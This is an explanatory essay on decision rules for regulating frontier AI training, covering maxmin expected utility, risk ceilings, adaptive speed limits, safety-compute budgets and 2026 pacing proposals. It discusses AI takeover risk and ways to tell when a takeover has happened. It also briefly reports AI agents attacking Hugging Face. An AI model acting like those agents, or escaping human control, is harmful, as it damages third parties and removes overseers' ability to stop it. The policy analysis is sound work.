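Daniel Ellsberg's example shows how people can distrust probabilities without ignoring them. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. Another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. No single probability for the second urn explains this, because red and black would both have to be less than 50 percent likely. A range of probabilities does, because if the share of red balls could be anything from 30 to 70 percent, the lowest chance of winning with either colour is 30 percent, compared with 50 percent for the first urn.

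In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out conditions on preferences that imply a rule of this kind, now called maxmin expected utility. Like Wald's rule, it ranks options by their lowest expected value across a set of probabilities. One of their conditions is a preference for hedging, much like Milnor's convexity.

Suppose the government's best estimate of p is one in 10,000, but it can't rule out anything up to one in 100. Training has an expected value of +0.9 at the best estimate and −9 at the top of the range. The rule uses the lowest expected value, −9, so the government restricts. In the running example, the government restricts whenever the top of the credible range is above one in 1,000. If new evidence brought the top down to one in 2,000, the lowest expected value would be +0.5 and the government would train.

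The rule becomes maximin when p is completely unknown and expected value when p is known exactly. It adds little when people disagree about the risk from AI as a whole, because even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent is above the break-even probability of 0.1 percent. It matters more for a single training run, where the credible range could easily include values both above and below break-even.

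Maxmin expected utility doesn't always favour restriction. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is between 8 and 10 percent under training and between 0 and 12 percent under a halt, where the range is wider because nobody has tried one. At the midpoints, the halt has the better expected value, about −60 against −89 for training. But the lowest expected values are about −120 for the halt and −99 for training, so the rule favours training. It penalises the option people know less about if that option's range of possible probabilities extends high enough.

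### Extra weight for bad outcomes

The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, which Pettigrew used in his argument about extinction, needs a precise probability. In the running example, training is worth

−999 + 1000 × r(1 − p)

where r represents the government's attitude to risk. The government restricts if r(1 − p) is below 0.999. If r(P) = Pᵏ, the break-even probability is roughly 0.001 ÷ k. It falls to about 0.00067 when k is 1.5 and to 0.0005 when k is 2.

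Moderate risk aversion therefore changes the verdict only when p is already close to the break-even probability. The government needs a k of just over 10 to restrict at a probability of one in 10,000. Someone with that k would take a certain gain of 1 unit over an even chance of 1,000 units or nothing. At one in a million, k has to be about 1,000. Few people are that cautious about anything else, so restriction at such low probabilities is hard to defend as ordinary risk aversion.

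The table compares the rules when the government knows that p is 0.0008 and when it knows only that p lies between 0.0001 and 0.01.

| Rule | Restricts training when | p = 0.0008 | p between 0.0001 and 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | The worst outcome of training is worse | Restrict | Restrict |
| Hurwicz, α = 0.5 | α is above 0.001 | Restrict | Restrict |
| Minimax regret | The loss exceeds the gain | Restrict | Restrict |
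| Maxmin expected utility | The top of the range is above 0.001 | Train | Restrict |
| Risk-weighted, k = 2 | p is above about 0.0005 | Restrict | Needs a single figure |
| Expected value | p is above 0.001 | Train | Needs a single figure |

If the government learned that p was one in a trillion, the first three rules would still favour restricting and the last three would favour training. Anyone who thinks learning this should change the decision has to reject Hurwicz's rule and minimax regret as well as maximin.

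### A speed limit for developers

A regulator can also use worst-case reasoning for one part of a problem and expected value for the rest. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) does this for a regulator that doesn't know what an AI company has learned or how much the company cares about harm to others.

In one model, a company decides at each date how far to scale up a technology, and it can't undo earlier steps. The further the technology spreads, the more society gains if it is good or loses if it is dangerous. People can find out which it is by scaling up, which may spread something dangerous, or by waiting, which delays the benefits. The company knows at least as much as the regulator. It may also bear too little of the harm or keep too much of the gain.

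The regulator can use taxes, caps or both. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a simple policy gives the best guarantee across everything the company might know and all the motives the model allows. The regulator works out the path it would follow if it controlled the technology itself, forbids the company to get ahead of that path, and lets the company go slower without penalty. The regulator adjusts the cap as evidence arrives, which is why Koh and Sanguanmoo call the policy an "adaptive speed limit".

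The first part of the proof shows that no policy can guarantee a better result than the regulator's own path, because the company might have no extra information for the regulator to exploit. The second part shows that a company that goes slower than the limit does no damage. Roughly, the company is at least as keen to scale up as the regulator would be with the same information, so if it holds back, perhaps because bad news may be coming, the regulator would also have wanted to hold back.

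Koh and Sanguanmoo's earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), has a similar result for quotas that change as the regulator learns, but in its model people can learn only by scaling up. The new model adds learning by waiting. In this model, if the technology has finitely many levels, the speed limit is the only policy that both has this guarantee and would never give the regulator reason to replace it partway through. A speed limit is still best in an extension where a dangerous technology can become safe over time, as safety research or new laws catch up.

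This result doesn't support maximin about catastrophe. The regulator plans for the worst case about the company's knowledge and motives, but it still assigns a probability to the technology being dangerous and maximises expected value when it plans its path. If the regulator in the running example were confident that p was one in 10,000 and had nothing more to learn, its speed limit wouldn't slow the company.

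### One percent a month

A risk ceiling limits danger directly instead of limiting the pace. *How to pace the US frontier*, published by the AI Futures Project in August 2026, sets out four options for the American government. The simplest is a temporary pause. Another is to make companies spend minimum shares of their compute on certain uses, for example 70 percent on serving customers and 25 percent on openly published safety research. A third is to let them use only models at least nine months old for AI research. The project prefers the fourth option, a ceiling on each company's risk, such as 1 percent existential risk per month, but considers it the hardest to carry out.

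A company that stays exactly at this ceiling has a 99 percent chance of getting through each month without a catastrophe. Over a year, the probability of catastrophe is

1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 0.114

or about 11 percent. The total is higher if several companies are at the ceiling and their risks are independent.

| Time at the ceiling | One company | Three companies |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 1% | 3% |
| One year | 11% | 30% |
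| Two years | 21% | 52% |

The AI Futures Project doesn't claim this is safe. In its worked example, development at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover over a year and a half. The ceiling would cut that to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. For comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. The project calls its figure "enormously high" in one sense.

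The project suggests setting the ceiling at the level the United States could achieve alone, and it estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. The 1 percent ceiling is therefore a judgment about what is feasible. In the running example, keeping three companies' total risk below 0.001 for a year would require a monthly ceiling of about one in 36,000 for each. Accepting anything like 1 percent makes sense only if a stricter limit would leave nearly as much danger, for instance because a rival would take over.

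A monthly ceiling also has the weakness that Vredenburgh found in thresholds for individual training runs. A company can comply every month while cumulative risk keeps growing. A limit on that total would prevent this, and companies would then have to decide when to use up their allowance.

### Measuring the risk

Nobody can test a ceiling by waiting to see what happens, since one failure would be irreversible. A good safety record is also weak evidence. One year without a catastrophe does little to distinguish a company with a 1 percent monthly risk, which has an 89 percent chance of such a year, from a company with a 5 percent monthly risk, which has a 54 percent chance.

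The AI Futures Project would give outside assessors the same access as employees and take a weighted average of their estimates. It warns that companies would press for low estimates, and that a government could use subjective judgments to punish a company it disliked. It adds that assessors would need to agree on when a takeover has happened, which might be when a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's own data centre, or when a billion people are dead. By the time the later signs appear, governments may have lost the power to respond.

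Averaging ignores how much the assessors disagree. If three assessors with equal weight put a company's monthly risk at 0.2, 0.5 and 2 percent, the average is 0.9 percent and the company passes. A regulator that followed maxmin expected utility would use the 2 percent and stop it. This is more cautious, but it lets a single alarmist assessor block any company, so the regulator would need a way to decide which estimates are credible.

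Because of these problems, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends using risk limits less directly. Companies would decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to choose which model capabilities should trigger extra safety measures, and then base most decisions on the capabilities, which are easier to test. Regulators in other industries have much better evidence for their risk estimates and rely on numerical limits more directly. In the British nuclear industry, for example, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

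Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* questions precise-looking figures for AI catastrophe. Drawing on its two writers' work on environmental risks, it calls for examining the actual routes to disaster and the assumptions behind the arithmetic. A ceiling could encourage that if assessors had to publish their reasoning, but not if they published only a percentage.

### Keeping to a ceiling without falling behind

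A regulator might promise both to cap monthly risk and to limit how late each advance in AI may arrive. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks when a regulator can keep both promises. The answer depends on how much a month of safety research improves safety, which nobody has measured.

Gan models one AI developer during the period between full automation of software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. The developer divides its compute, which doubles every six months, among customers, capabilities research, and safety research. Stronger models are more dangerous, and safety knowledge reduces the danger of every later model by the same proportion. Most of the other numbers follow the AI Futures Project's example. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk, and no advance may come more than 12 months late.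 The ceiling is about 4.9 percent a month for three companies together, or 1.6 percent each.

Without any safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as this ceiling allows. Cutting the danger by that factor takes nearly six halvings. If safety research is as productive as in Gan's main estimate and gets all the compute, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the developer needs at least 17.2 of the 30 months the deadline allows. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as estimated, no policy can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

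Gan proposes that the developer spend all its compute on safety research for a year, then follow its original development path 12 months late. Because its compute quadruples during that year, development then takes one-eighth of it instead of half, and the rest goes to more safety research. The plan keeps both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as estimated.

| Lowest productivity the regulator can't rule out, as a multiple of the estimate | What it can promise | Risk of catastrophe at that productivity | Loss of services over five years |
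|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.57 | Not both | | |
| 0.57 to 0.69 | Unknown | | |
| 0.69 | Both, after a year of safety research | 8% | 13% |
| 1 | Both, after 7.5 months of safety research | 8% | 4.1% |

The 13 percent is the share of AI services' five-year value that customers lose, including everything they would have received in the first two and a half years. If the year-long plan goes ahead and safety research is as productive as estimated, the risk falls to 2 percent. These results are much better than the ceiling alone would ensure, since a developer that stayed at the ceiling for the full 30 months would have about a 77 percent chance of catastrophe.

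Like maxmin expected utility, Gan's guarantee has to hold for every value in a credible range, and it fails in a similar way when the range is too wide. If safety research might be worthless, the regulator can't promise any ceiling below the danger the final model would pose without protection. Slowing down could then even make things worse, because a dangerous model is in use for longer at each stage. In one case, requiring minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points if the research achieves nothing.

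The model also bears on Bostrom's advice to move quickly at first and wait near the end. Under Gan's main assumptions, a year-long pause does the most good at the start, when it cuts the risk from 75 to 15 percent, because early safety knowledge protects every later model. The best time to pause moves to about month nine if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of the early knowledge goes out of date. Bostrom's advice depends on early lessons not carrying over well to stronger systems.

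Gan's percentages follow from the AI Futures Project's judgments and are not independent estimates of the risk. The model assumes that the developer obeys, that regulators can measure the danger, and that the danger ends when the most capable system is complete. Each of these assumptions could fail in practice. The necessary bound is more robust than the percentages because the same calculation works with any starting figures.

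### Choosing a safety budget by regret

In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) uses minimax regret to choose how a developer should divide its compute before anyone knows how safety research works. The regret of a fixed division is how much worse it does than the best division for the kind of safety research that turns out to exist.

Minimax regret suits this question better than maximin. If safety research might achieve nothing, then in the worst case moving compute from customers to safety research leaves the danger unchanged, so maximin gives no reason to do it. Minimax regret can justify the move, because a government that skipped safety research in a world where it worked would do far worse than if it had made the best choice.

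In the cases Gan tests, committing early to fixed shares does almost as well as knowing the technology in advance. The exception is safety research that also makes models more capable. It brings forward the danger it was meant to reduce, and it changes how much worse each division does than knowing in advance.

Gan also calculates how much safety research could achieve if the regulator did know how well it worked. Customers give up 11.5 percent of the value of services during the development period, and the developer does more of its safety research early. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent with a lower starting risk. Slowing capability research as well lowers the probability by less than one more percentage point at that budget. At least under Gan's assumptions, a government could therefore get much of the benefit without delaying the frontier,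 although a remaining risk of 51 percent would still be a reason to spend more or to slow down as well.

### Pacing the frontier

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower progress in AI capabilities in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026). He says he changed his mind because AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and because the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a more capable swarm might do. He thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger. He proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies agree on standards and limits, and that governments seek a global agreement. According to Noahpinion, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, the heads of OpenAI and xAI, quickly agreed.

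Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the chance of disaster from AI depends on how people build it, and he rejects the comparison to a throw of the dice with fixed odds. The running example treats p as fixed, but expected value can account for his point if the table has separate rows for training now and training after more safety work, each with its own probability. He also calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. His position is therefore much closer to expected value than to maximin, and it differs from the bills that would prohibit superintelligence.

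The November essay proposes principles for legislation. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and a regulator could extend the wait, making it a simple version of a speed limit that responds to evidence. Regulators could also stop companies from training or releasing a model that reached a given level of capability without matching safeguards, which resembles what Koessler and her co-authors recommended. Anthropic has begun a 14-day version of the wait and has postponed the main training of its next model from November to January.

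For a government that follows maxmin expected utility, such waits and evaluators are worth having mainly if they can lower the highest credible probability of catastrophe. If a wait lowered that probability from 0.002 to 0.0005, the rule would recommend training rather than restricting in the running example, even if the best estimate stayed at one in 10,000. If evaluators found new dangers, the highest credible probability would rise and the government would have reason to extend the wait.

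Amodei's proposals would also let the authorities block models that pose an unacceptable risk to society, so somebody has to decide what is acceptable. In *What Amodei’s call for an AI pause gets wrong*, Ramos objects to letting companies that profit from the products make that decision or assess the risk. President Trump has dismissed the dangers, saying they "won't happen", according to The Indian Express' *Let AI safety catch up*. If he were certain of that, every rule in this section would favour training, because catastrophe would no longer be one of the possible states.
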